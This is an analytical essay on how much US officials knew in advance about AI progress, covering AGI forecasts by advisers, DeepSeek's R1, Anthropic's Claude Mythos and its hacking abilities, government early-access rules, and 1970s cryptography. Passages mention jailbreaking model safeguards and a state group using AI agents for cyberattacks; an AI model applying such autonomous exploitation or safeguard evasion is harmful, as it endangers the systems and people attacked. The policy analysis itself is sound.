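On 9 December 2024, with 42 days left in the job, Buchanan spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he describes a shift in AI from programs that learn a single task to general-purpose models. He made the point "without getting into the AGI discussion", and said these models would be valuable to national security "even if they're not general intelligence". He gave no date for AGI, so the talk is not evidence that a serving official was forecasting it.

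Buchanan said that many officials understood frontier AI less well than officials had understood nuclear weapons, radar and microprocessors, because the Defense Department had paid for the early work on those technologies. The government did share some expertise with the companies. Employees at the laboratories told him that they knew little about the overlap between AI and biology, and were grateful for help from the Energy and Defense departments. Classified knowledge is probably most useful in this kind of work, because it helps testers recognise a dangerous answer, but it doesn't help much in predicting when a model will be able to give one.

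The government also had some pre-release access by then, because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, a small federal testing body, examine their models. Buchanan said these included an OpenAI system released the previous Friday. Seeing a model slightly early helps very little in predicting when AGI will arrive.

By March 2025 Buchanan was a private citizen and much more definite. He told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that he disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit systems arriving in the next couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. The newsletter Understanding AI summarised his view as transformative AI before the end of the decade. The claim that the government "knows" this came from the New York Times headline, whereas Buchanan was describing an expectation. He defended it by saying that one could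 "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that the technology was coming soon, which anyone with the published results could do.

He may have been bolder in March because he no longer spoke for the president. The public evidence had also changed. Eleven days after his talk, OpenAI announced o3, which scored much higher than earlier models on difficult mathematics and programming tests, and many outsiders shortened their forecasts.

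Klein pressed Buchanan on why an administration that expected something so large had done so little beyond asking companies for voluntary cooperation and safety data. Buchanan replied that officials need to understand what they are doing before they act. He called the chip controls an exception because they were worth having early anyway. This is a reasonable answer, but few of the administration's recorded actions would have made sense only to someone who expected AGI by 2029. The best candidate is its work on electricity. In September 2024 the White House brought in the heads of AI companies, data centre builders and utilities to discuss power shortages, and Buchanan then studied the problem on the president's instructions. But his host at CSIS put the largest companies' planned spending on data centres and energy at $300 billion for 2025 alone. Officials could see from those plans that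 power would run short, whatever they thought about AGI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, disagreed with Buchanan after looking at much the same public evidence. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, he accepted that AGI would matter a great deal when it came, but saw almost no chance of its arriving within two to three years.

### Sullivan's phone calls

Jake Sullivan, who ranked above Buchanan in the national security hierarchy, was less sure. In an August 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said the government had to plan for the "distinct possibility" of transformative AI within a couple of years. He did not consider it certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very capable people disagreed. Some told him it was coming fast, while others said several things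 had to happen first and might take a long time.

While in office, Sullivan met the leaders of all the frontier laboratories, along with sceptics, investors and academics. He recalled that demonstrations "going back years now to early in my time" had impressed him, because seeing a language model work is different from hearing about it. If his memory of the timing is right, he saw the technology well before President Biden did. But he did not say whether the models were unreleased, and GPT-3 was already on sale for most of his tenure.

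Sullivan's reaction to *AI 2027* is more revealing. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 scenario had held up well, published this one with several co-authors in April 2025. It imagines AI systems speeding up AI research until they far surpass people. Sullivan read it, sent it to many others and phoned technologists to ask, "how right is this?" Some said it was entirely credible, and others found it less so.

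Sullivan had received the country's most sensitive intelligence for four years, yet he was asking private experts to assess *AI 2027*, a free document by an outsider. This seems unlikely if a secret government estimate had already settled the question. He had been out of office for about three months when *AI 2027* came out, so he could have missed something new, but any finding from before January 2025 would have given him a basis for judging it himself. He still had no single forecast the following winter. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he discussed a *Foreign Affairs* article that set out eight scenarios for AI.

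### What Ball could learn from inside

Dean Ball gave the most detailed account of what an adviser learns from access to the companies. He advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from April to August 2025 and led the drafting of the administration's AI Action Plan. Soon afterwards he told Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, that he didn't "know tremendously more" than Labenz did about what went on inside the frontier laboratories.

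When Labenz asked about secret briefings, Ball said that companies did share non-public information, which was sometimes important to his decisions, but that none presented a road map to AGI. He said that government employees were not known for keeping secrets and that the companies were careful about what they told them.

Before Ball joined the government, he had friends who were researchers at the laboratories, and he could ask them questions. Once he had a government email address, the researchers grew nervous and wanted their company's policy staff present, and the policy staff brought a script. The policy staff usually designed briefings for officials who knew little about AI. At one briefing, Ball asked a well-known researcher technical questions, and the researcher answered in detail until the policy staff became uneasy. Ball said he had felt better informed about the laboratories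 when he was outside government, though he wasn't certain that he had been.

Other obstacles were more mundane. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an official who wants to put the same question to ten or more members of the public, including companies, must first go through a lengthy approval process. Different offices also unknowingly requested the same briefings, so 20 officials might ask a company's staff in one week how much electricity they would need. White House computers could not run language models, which Ball attributed to a records law passed after Watergate. Sullivan also said he used these tools much less in office than afterwards. A White House adviser on AI policy could therefore have less everyday experience of the models than an ordinary subscriber.

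Ball's comparison is limited because Labenz was better connected than most informed outsiders. He knew researchers at the laboratories and had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. Officials who knew only as much as Labenz may still have known somewhat more than people who relied only on published papers.

Ball may also have been too junior to know everything that other officials knew. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) gives his former title as senior policy adviser. In an interview with Statecraft, he said that his boss, Michael Kratsios, held the much higher rank of assistant to the president, and that below that level influence depends on who is in the room. Sacks or an intelligence chief could have attended meetings that Ball never heard about. But Ball had no obvious reason to play down what he knew. He was returning to work as a commentator, where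 a reputation for inside knowledge would have helped him, and he did not join OpenAI until the following year. When a senior Trump official and an adviser attacked his views on regulation in July 2026, Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) still described him as an architect of the Action Plan.

Wiblin (2025), in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years. Ball's own forecast was too imprecise to reveal much, since Buchanan and Marcus could probably both accept it.

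### Sacks and Krishnan in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it a smaller step than they had expected. Two days later David Sacks, an investor and Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, posted a statement on X, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces in full. He wrote that the "doomers" had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he said, the best models were getting similar test scores, their makers kept overtaking one another, and different models were becoming good at different things. He called predictions of apocalyptic job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself", though he allowed that the situation could change.

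All of Sacks's evidence came from public models and test results, and it supports a narrower conclusion than readers drew from it. A close race is a good reason to doubt that one company is about to pull far ahead, but five evenly matched companies could all reach AGI in 2028. His post therefore contradicts a particular account of how AGI would arrive more than it contradicts Buchanan's date.

Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, contradicted Buchanan in a post on X that month, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He said he would write about it separately and did not define "imminent". GPT-5 was decent evidence for him if he meant within months, but one model release in August 2025 could not have disproved a forecast of AGI during Trump's term, which had more than three years left. It was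 also public knowledge that GPT-5 was not the best OpenAI could do, because the company's gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad in July had come from an unreleased model.

The two advisers' views matched a shift in their industry. Goldman (2025) reported later that month, in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, that technology leaders who had recently talked constantly about AGI were dropping the subject. Sam Altman, who had suggested in January that AGI was close, now said that the term was not useful. Even if Sacks and Krishnan had seen secret evidence that AGI was far away, their public views were the same ones that the public mood would have led them to.

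Krishnan's verdict looks worse now, given what AI has since done in mathematics. The administration itself became much more worried about frontier models in 2026. Whether Buchanan was right will depend partly on how AGI is defined.

### Could secret evidence have settled the matter?

Buchanan said AGI was probably close, Sullivan said it might be, and Krishnan said the idea was finished. If the government had held secret evidence that fixed AGI's arrival to within a few years, advisers who had seen it should have given roughly the same answer. Their disagreement suggests that no such evidence existed and that each of them was interpreting an uncertain public record.

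How far this should move anyone depends on how likely the advisers were to disagree in either case. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of disagreement if decisive evidence exists ÷ chance of disagreement if it doesn't)

Someone might start with a 10 percent suspicion that decisive secret evidence existed, and think that advisers would contradict one another in public 20 percent of the time if it did and 60 percent of the time if it didn't. Seeing them disagree would then lower the odds from 1:9 to 1:27, or a little under 4 percent. These inputs are invented, and someone who thinks disagreement was nearly as likely either way might use 50 percent instead of 20. The suspicion would then fall only to about 8 percent.

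One reason to choose the higher number is that the advisers may have seen different things, even if they all had clearances. Buchanan and Sullivan left the day Trump's team arrived, and by August 2025 Sacks and Krishnan had had seven more months of company briefings. Secret evidence from 2024 would presumably have stayed in the agencies' files. Buchanan told CSIS that he was happy to help his successors, but nobody outside knows whether they asked.

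Comparing Buchanan with Sullivan avoids most of this difficulty. They served the same president over the same period, and Buchanan had worked on Sullivan's National Security Council staff before moving to the chief of staff's office. Sullivan probably had access to everything Buchanan saw and much more, yet he was less confident. They disagreed only in degree, so this comparison is a less demanding test than the clash with Krishnan.

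Politics is a more serious problem for the argument. The Trump administration wanted light regulation of AI, and Fortune (2026) describes Sacks as equating the pessimists' approach with giving up the race for dominance. Believing that AGI was about to arrive would have strengthened the case for rules and made it harder to justify letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, a decision Sullivan criticised that summer. Buchanan was defending his record and advising AI companies. Each of them took the view that best suited the policies he supported, so their statements are imperfect evidence of what they privately believed.

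This objection also applies to the headline about what the government "knows". If politics and reputation shape advisers' statements so heavily that disagreement among them is weak evidence against secret government knowledge, then Buchanan's confidence in his interview is weak evidence for it.

Officials may also have had good evidence and ignored it, which Ball's account makes quite plausible. He compared working in government to sitting in a glass cube while everyone outside shouts at you. An analyst somewhere in an intelligence agency could have written an excellent forecast of AI progress that neither Sullivan nor Sacks ever read. That analyst would have known something, but the people making policy would have been no better informed.

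The reasons the advisers gave are stronger evidence than the fact that they disagreed. Buchanan cited trend lines, Sullivan cited a split among experts, and Sacks cited the performance of released models. None of them hinted at a decisive fact he could not discuss. Officials do hint at such things, as Ball did when he declined to name the technologies that might disrupt the field.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

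A second test came on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. Data Center Dynamics described it as performing similarly to OpenAI's o1, although DeepSeek said it had used comparatively few and less powerful chips. A week later American technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, and Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries". Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that the administration, like investors, "appears to have been blindsided".

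Informed outsiders had been discussing DeepSeek for months. In May 2024 it had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies by selling access to its V2 model very cheaply. In November ChinaTalk translated a long interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and described DeepSeek in the title as the quiet leader of China's AI race. That month the company also previewed the reasoning model that became R1.

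The most important document came out on 26 December, when DeepSeek published a technical report on V3, the model underlying R1. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives its training compute:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, a much weaker model from two years earlier. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, which at its assumed price of $2 an hour comes to about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had left OpenAI, said the same day that the company had trained a frontier-grade model on "a joke of a budget". Anyone who read DeepSeek's report learned this a month before the news shook the markets.

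Trump's remark is weak evidence that the government as a whole was surprised. He told American industries to wake up, but did not say that he had been surprised himself. He had been in office for a week, so the remark reveals almost nothing about what the intelligence agencies had been tracking. He mentioned how he had learned of the company's cheaper methods: "I've been reading about China and some of the companies in China".

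Buchanan told Klein that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023, when the company released its first coding model. He said this after the company had become famous, so hindsight may have influenced his recollection. Even if his account is accurate, his team noticed DeepSeek at the same time as outsiders who saw the same public release. Investors had every reason to read the V3 report but took a month to react, which suggests that in January 2025 people had access to the information but were not paying attention to it.

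## Claude Mythos and early government access in 2026

Until 2024, officials had to rely on developers' chosen demonstrations to learn what unreleased models could do. In August 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for telling the public about the tests.

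The institute's new testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, used this access that autumn to run joint tests with its British counterpart. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, mainly for their abilities in biology, hacking and software development. This gave a few officials a short head start, though not on anything very surprising. OpenAI had been selling a preview of o1 since September, so anyone could already see roughly what the finished model would be like.

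Early access then lost political support. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which had required developers to share safety test results with the government. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the testing body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Less than a year later, one model led the same administration to seek early access again.

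### From the first internal use to the announcement

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), signs during training had worried the company enough that it first spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour, which it had never done before. In tests, the model found "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and it could exploit them without human help.

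On 20 March, the White House published a proposed framework for AI legislation, which GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation* describes as largely giving American companies free rein. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for 24 days by then. Either the framework's drafters had not heard about the model, or they had and did not think it changed anything.

The public learned about Mythos by accident on 26 March. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a data store that anyone could search. The draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic then confirmed that the model existed and that some customers were already testing it.

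Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Anthropic told The Verge only that it had briefed senior officials, and declined to name them. The leak was on a Thursday night and the Axios article came out that Sunday, so the briefings had probably begun before the leak. But no published account gives the date of the first warning or proves that any official heard of Mythos before Fortune's readers did.

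Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. It considered a general release too dangerous, so it set up Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 companies and other organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks in Washington to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) notes that many of the bankers were already in town for another meeting.

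| Date in 2026 | Who | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | An early version of the model |
| By 26 March | Some Anthropic customers | The model, for testing |
| 26 March | The public | Its name and the leaked claim about hacking |
| By 29 March | Top US officials | Private warnings |
| Before 7 April | Research groups METR and Epoch AI, and unnamed government organisations | The model, for testing |
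| 7 April | More than 40 organisations | The model, for repairing software |
| 7 April | The public | Detailed test results |
| By 21 April | The National Security Agency | The model |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, a newer model with safeguards against hacking |

The bank meeting is good evidence that a government acted early on an AI advance. Bessent and Powell could hardly have arranged it after reading that day's announcement, so the Treasury was probably acting on what Anthropic had told officials. However, officials were only briefly ahead of the public, and the leaked draft had revealed the main point twelve days before. They also knew early only because Anthropic chose to tell them, and the company decided what to share and when.

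### Uneven access inside the government

Two weeks after the announcement, some of the agencies with the most obvious need for Mythos still did not have it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants from hackers. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do but had not given it access. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff under the Trump administration, though it is unclear whether this slowed its efforts. The Treasury was still negotiating for access, even though its own secretary had warned the banks.

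The NSA, by contrast, was already using Mythos despite the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that NSA staff were impressed by how quickly the model searched for flaws. On 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House to discuss Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration wanted wider access to the model.

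Officials in Britain and Canada also reacted to Mythos a week or more after the public announcement. The governor of the Bank of England named it as a risk in a speech on 15 April, and Canada's finance minister called it an "unknown unknown", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*.

Later accounts describe the White House working out its response as it went. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) reports that a White House briefing helped alarm Vice President JD Vance. In an April call, he told the heads of the largest AI companies that he feared attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. The White House put Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in charge of the response, which frustrated officials who wanted more say. *Scott Bessent has been raising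 the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly.

The White House also asked Anthropic not to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. It was worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well. Anthropic denied that computing power was a problem. Transformer points out that no law gave the White House authority to block the expansion, so Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

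Officials could have settled many of these questions before any such model existed. They did not need secret information to decide which agencies should have access to a model that was good at hacking, or who should coordinate the response. As with the Biden White House's inventory of AI regulations in 2023, the timing of this basic work suggests that officials had not expected to need it so soon.

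### Had progress plateaued?

In an interview on 13 April for The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026), Ball said that "a bunch of people" in the administration were realising that AI had not plateaued, although some officials had predicted the summer before that it would. He added, "The administration was not prepared to deal with this." Ball did not name those officials, but David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan had both said in August 2025 that AGI was not near.

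Ball's remark is second-hand, because he had left government eight months earlier and was describing other people's beliefs. He also had strong views on AI policy, but his part in the AI Action Plan gave him some reason to defend the administration's preparations. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who worked on AI and chips, gave a similar account. He told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that Mythos had caused a "sea change" in Washington. Sacks, by contrast, said on his podcast that people were treating Mythos like an existential threat, and that it wasn't one as long as everyone used such tools to improve their defences.

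Informed outsiders had good reasons to reject the idea of a plateau well before April. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's AI agents against about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "high capability" for cybersecurity. The same week Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could find previously unknown flaws in working software. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had also noted that advanced models were finding large numbers of zero-days for the first time.

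These developments were public, so an official who still believed in a plateau in March was less up to date than informed outsiders. But few of those outsiders would have predicted how much Mythos would improve on earlier models. Forecasters had already underestimated AI performance on a cybersecurity test at the end of 2025 by 20 percentage points, and Mythos was better than the earlier trend implied.

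Anthropic measured how far the model exceeded the trend by combining scores on many tests into one index of general ability. It drew one straight line through its best models' scores up to a certain date and another through the scores after it, then compared how steeply the lines rose:

slope ratio = rate of improvement after the date ÷ rate of improvement before it

A ratio of 1 would mean progress had continued at the same pace. Anthropic tried three dates and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The result is uncertain because the lines are based on only a few models and few existing tests were hard enough to measure Mythos well. Anthropic also did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

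Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers, and keeps the details secret. An outsider extending the public trend could have expected better models in 2026, but could not have known about the research that made Claude Mythos better than the trend predicted. Officials could not have known either, unless Anthropic told them. For some weeks, only Anthropic knew about the improvement beyond the trend, which surprised almost everyone else.

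### Executive Order 14409

In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House was also drafting an order to make such access routine. Trump postponed the order on 21 May, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a slimmer version on 2 June.

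*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design classified benchmarks for a model's hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the NSA uses the benchmarks to decide, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model under development qualified and, if it did, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government would help to choose. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence.

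*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that the May draft allowed the government a 90-day head start, while some industry officials wanted 14 days.

The 30 days end when a model is released to partners, which may be long before its release to the public. If the framework had existed earlier and Anthropic had used it for Mythos Preview, the government could have had the model from 8 March, 30 days before Project Glasswing began. Anthropic's staff would still have had it 12 days before the government. The public would have waited another three months for Fable 5, the first model of that generation open to everyone.

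The framework has gaps. The Congressional Research Service notes that a developer can decline to take part, and that narrow criteria could leave out important models. The order also left "covered frontier model" undefined until the benchmarks were ready. Since those benchmarks measure hacking, a model could be much more capable than earlier ones in biology or persuasion and still not qualify. The developer might still show it to CAISI under their separate agreement.

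### The controls of 12 June

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked hacking and other high-risk work. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, only to a few trusted partners.

On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent. Jassy was concerned that people could "jailbreak" the models, or get them to ignore their safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that put both models under export controls. Foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could no longer use them, even inside the United States. To keep serving Americans, the company would have had to verify every user's identity. It withdrew both models from everyone instead.

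According to *Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, the department let specific trusted partners use the models again on 26 June, after progress on the safeguards. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the models returned on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) welcomed the reversal on behalf of companies and allies that use such models for defence, but called the administration's approach volatile.

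An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order. The charge is odd because the order was voluntary and the framework was not due until 1 August, but it suggests that officials already expected developers to act as if the framework were in force.

The episode shows that officials may learn little from a model before its release. If they had tested the two models by 9 June, the results did not lead them to stop the release. They acted after a phone call from the head of another company, two days after the public had begun using Fable 5. McGuire thought that jailbreaks would become rarer if the NSA and CISA stress-tested models with the developers. His interviewer pointed out that a model may still behave quite differently once far more people have access to it. Public use may therefore reveal weaknesses that a 30-day testing period would miss.

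The controls were costly and sudden, so they are good evidence that officials now took AI hacking seriously. But they responded to models Anthropic had already released. In October 2022, by contrast, the Biden administration had restricted chips because of what future models might do.

OpenAI was more careful to involve the government. It consulted the administration before previewing its most advanced cyber model in the spring, and later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, concluded that a licensing system now existed in practice. If so, developers have a strong reason to show officials any model they want to release, whether or not the law requires it. That makes early access more dependable, but only for models intended for release.

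### Models that stay inside the company

Developers finish training a model weeks or months before they sell it. During that time they teach it to refuse harmful requests, reduce the cost of running it and improve it on important tasks. Their staff can already use it, often to help build the next model. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

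Officials have no assured way of learning about a model that a company intends to keep to itself. Under the June order, the period of government access depends on a planned release to partners, so it never begins for such a model. The framework lets developers ask officials about models still under development but doesn't require them to. The export controls had the same limitation, since they named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to a reportedly leaked version of the letter. Some reports suggest that Anthropic finished training a successor in late June, while the controls were still partly in force, and that the successor was not subject to them.

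The institute cites Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, as an extreme case. The company has never released a model, so the government has had no release to review. The institute says officials have no visibility into the company at all. That may be too strong, since a company can brief officials privately, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But officials cannot ask good questions about a model they do not know exists.

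The institute proposes that the government close the gap by interpreting the existing framework to include internal models, requiring companies to hand over any model that beats their previous best on the classified benchmarks, or having them report regularly on what their internal models can do. It argues for these remedies because it wants the government to have the most capable hacking tools and fears that foreign spies will steal them. That gives it reason to emphasise the danger, but its description of the gap is consistent with the text of the order.

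Even if it works as intended, the framework therefore leaves the developer ahead of the government. If a company uses a model internally for two months before giving it to partners, and the government has access for the last 30 days, the company's staff will have had the model to themselves for the first month. They will also have seen the research that produced it and may have begun training its successor. Officials learn of a capability somewhat earlier than the public does, but the developer can still judge better what will come next.

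### What the secrecy may conceal

The administration has kept the framework secret since August. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. People disagree about what this secrecy means.

Some of what the government knows must be real and important. In June, the Associated Press reported that Mythos had found flaws in highly sensitive government computer systems during a testing exercise. Mythos found them within hours, according to Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026). The details would help an attacker, so the government has good reason to hide them, and no outsider could have worked them out from published research. The results of the classified benchmarks may be similar, since a public list of which systems each model can break into would also help attackers.

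The Semafor columnist who thinks there is little to hide so far compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which people could fly long before anyone knew how to make them safe. Nobody fully understands how language models work, and private companies know much more about AI safety than the government does. On this view, secret tests cannot certify a model as safe because nobody has a test that can. The framework's practical value is the head start it gives the government in hacking and defence. But he agrees with safety advocates that the secrecy has a drawback. He writes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that hiding the whole process does not inspire confidence in the government's ability to evaluate models.

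The government may well hold secrets about what current models can do to particular computer systems, but it could still have little to hide about safety. Those secrets would not give it better forecasts of AI progress, and its conduct in 2026 gives little sign that it had such forecasts. Officials with a reliable private forecast would probably not have published a hands-off framework in March and then changed course within weeks. Apart from the warnings about cryptography at the end of the year, the published accounts contain no example of officials knowing about an important AI advance that its developer had not told them about.

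Early access could eventually give the government an advantage that no company has. Each developer knows its own unreleased models well but can only guess at its rivals'. An office that tests models from all five companies could compare them before the public sees any of them, and might notice, for example, that several companies were making the same unexpected progress at once.

Whether anyone can use this advantage depends on the office that does the testing. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Reporting this way could get test results to senior officials faster, but it could also make staff more reluctant to report results that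 those officials would not welcome.

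## Cryptography, where governments did know first

Cryptography is the best reason to take the idea of a secret government lead seriously. In the 1970s, British and American agencies knew of important discoveries years before university researchers published them, and kept quiet about it for decades. Participants have since described what they knew and when, so we can measure these leads and ask whether the same could have happened with language models.

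### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages needed to share a key, secret information that both locked and unlocked the messages. They had to meet first or send the key by trusted courier, which was slow and expensive for an army with thousands of radios.

Public-key encryption removes that step. The recipient makes two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

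A toy example shows how this can work. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the number 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33:

4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31

The recipient raises 31 to the power 7, the private key, and again keeps the remainder:

31⁷ = 27,512,614,111, which leaves a remainder of 4

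Someone who knows the two primes can easily calculate the private key. Splitting 33 into 3 and 11 is easy, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to split the product of two primes that are hundreds of digits long.

James Ellis, an engineer at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the general idea in 1969. His internal paper of January 1970 showed that such a scheme was possible in principle, but he had no practical method. In November 1973, Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had joined the agency that autumn, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening, with a method very close to the example above. In January 1974, his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

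Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key encryption in November 1976, along with a method for agreeing on a secret key. The following spring Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found the method now called RSA. GCHQ, whose researchers had made the same discoveries earlier, kept them secret until December 1997, a few weeks after the death of James Ellis, who first had the idea there.

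GCHQ gained little from discovering the method first. Computers of the time were too slow to make it attractive, and the agency did not foresee later uses such as protecting online shopping.

Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, claimed that his agency had known of public-key encryption even earlier, in the 1960s. No published document confirms this. GCHQ's claim is much stronger because it released the original papers.

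### The clue inside DES

In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and the NSA advised on the design. The American government adopted DES for unclassified data, and banks around the world used it. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each using eight fixed tables that replace short strings of bits with others. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the tables. Hellman and others found odd patterns in them and suspected a back door that would let the NSA read messages.

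Eli Biham and Shamir, the same Shamir who had helped to invent RSA, found the real explanation by accident. In 1990 they published differential cryptanalysis, a general way of attacking ciphers. The attacker gets the target to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen pattern of bits, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. With an ideal cipher, the differences would reveal nothing. With DES, one useful pattern survives two rounds about once in every 234 attempts. The attacker needs it to survive six times in a row:

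(1/234)⁶ ≈ 1/2⁴⁷

The attack on full DES therefore needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages, too many to be practical. Biham and Shamir then tried changing the tables.

| Version of DES | Chosen messages needed |
|---|---|
| Original tables | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) |
| Same tables in a different order | 2³⁸ (about 270 billion) |
| Random tables | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |

Almost any change made DES much weaker, so designers who had never heard of the attack would have been very unlikely to pick tables that resisted it so well.

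Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, confirmed the suspicion in a 1994 paper in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. The team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the reasons secret, because explaining the design would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

Outsiders could examine this evidence from 1975, when the government published the design. They noticed that the tables were unusual but drew the wrong conclusion, and interpreted them correctly only after making the discovery themselves. DES is weaker against linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that the Japanese researcher Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993, so the designers had probably not thought of that attack.

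| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Almost 7 years |
| Method using products of primes | Cocks, November 1973 | RSA, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Almost 3 years |
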